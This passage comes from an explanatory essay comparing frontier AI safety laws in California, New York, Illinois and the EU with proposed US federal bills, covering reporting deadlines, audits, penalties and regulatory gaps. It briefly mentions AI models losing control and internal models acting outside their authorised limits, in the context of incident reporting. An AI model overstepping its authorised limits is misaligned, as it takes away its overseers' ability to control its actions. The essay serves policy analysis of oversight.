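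10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days, to reach the threshold. Few university groups could come near it.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, though it may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains. The developer sends summaries of the risks from internal deployment to the state in confidence.

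New York's RAISE Act is similar. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that large developers can already register with the state and will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law adds part of what Responsible Care lacked. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither of the other states requires. The law also provides for audit results to be published, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

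The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to write a safety framework, report each model's risks to the Commission, and normally have outsiders evaluate each model.

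The comparison below covers the laws' main terms. Some details for California and Illinois come from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
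|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main target | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
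| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the code calls for outside evaluation of models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A company that just meets the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company $20 million by avoiding a delay. Under the formula S > d × F, a $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a European fine could reach $600 million, which would be enough to deter it if the chance of detection were above about 3%. A public lawsuit would also hurt a company's reputation, so the total American penalty is larger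 than the fine.

California's legislators had considered stronger terms, but amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement that companies publish assessments of internal models, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic supported the bill.

### Gaps in the laws

Companies still largely write the rules that these laws enforce. California requires a framework to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the state fine a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company that promises to pause at a clear threshold can therefore break the law by carrying on, unlike one that promises only to "consider" pausing. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

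The US Securities and Exchange Commission tried rules of this kind in 2004, when it let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market.

The audits in Illinois will only partly solve this problem. A compliance auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but if the company's framework is weak, an honest auditor will still find that it complied. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, judged how well people ran the plant, and INPO discouraged box-ticking.

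The thresholds also leave out most of the field. That is sensible for a group that studies plant diseases, but less so for a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue. In California such a company still has to report serious incidents, but the section on penalties covers only large developers. A group can also get strong abilities with far less computing power than the threshold by distilling or retraining someone else's model. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research.

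Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026), of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the attack of July 2026 probably fell below the reporting thresholds of all three state laws. They add that companies have to submit little more than a summary even when an incident does qualify, and that no federal rule requires them to report on internal models.

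The California threshold is high partly because legislators raised it. According to the State Assembly's analysis, they narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Such a reporting system leaves out most of the near misses that would help to prevent disasters. INPO, by contrast, sent lessons from its inspections to every operator, with the site's name removed.

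Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress could ask every frontier company, among other things, how often in the past year an internal model acted outside its authorised limits and how many of those cases the company disclosed. The answers would show how common such behaviour is, which the companies' published accounts do not.

### Enforcement and the federal bills

These laws have had little time to produce results. New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force, and California's has applied for less than a year. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the state's civil penalty, so enforcement there will depend heavily on that office's priorities and technical staff.

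Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
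- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the nuclear model because its evaluators would not depend on the company's invitation. It would also directly cover a case like Hugging Face. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and only one Republican backs it. The power to block a release would not address an accident during testing unless it also covered internal deployment.

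### The case against regulation

Opponents argue that separate state laws force companies to follow many sets of rules. Levi and colleagues call the result an "emerging patchwork". So far, the state laws on frontier safety are fairly uniform. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that together they amount to a national standard in practice. A company with a single framework and a 24-hour reporting procedure could meet most of their requirements. The objection would be much stronger if 20 more states passed conflicting laws.

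A more serious worry is that legislators will write the wrong rules. For example, if Congress had written the 1976 containment rules for recombinant DNA into law, biologists might have spent years in expensive laboratories guarding against a harmless bacterium, and medicines such as insulin made by bacteria might have come later. AI changes faster than genetics did, and a threshold based on computing power could soon exclude dangerous models and cover safe ones.

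Governments may also lack the experts they need to regulate well. The National Commission doubted that regulators would ever match the oil industry's expertise, partly because they cannot pay as much. AI companies pay even more for scarce specialists. An agency that does not understand what it inspects may approve a dangerous system and give the public false confidence. Even an expert agency can hesitate to act, as the Davis-Besse case shows.

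California's approach is partly a response to these objections. Fisher Phillips contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier, vetoed bill that would have imposed strict liability. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

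The objections are strongest against detailed technical rules and weakest against reporting and inspection. Legislators do not need to know which safeguards work to require reports of near misses, and those reports would give them the evidence they lack. Binding rules can also be flexible. Fredrickson could amend the NIH guidelines in a few months, and a university that ignored them risked losing its funding.
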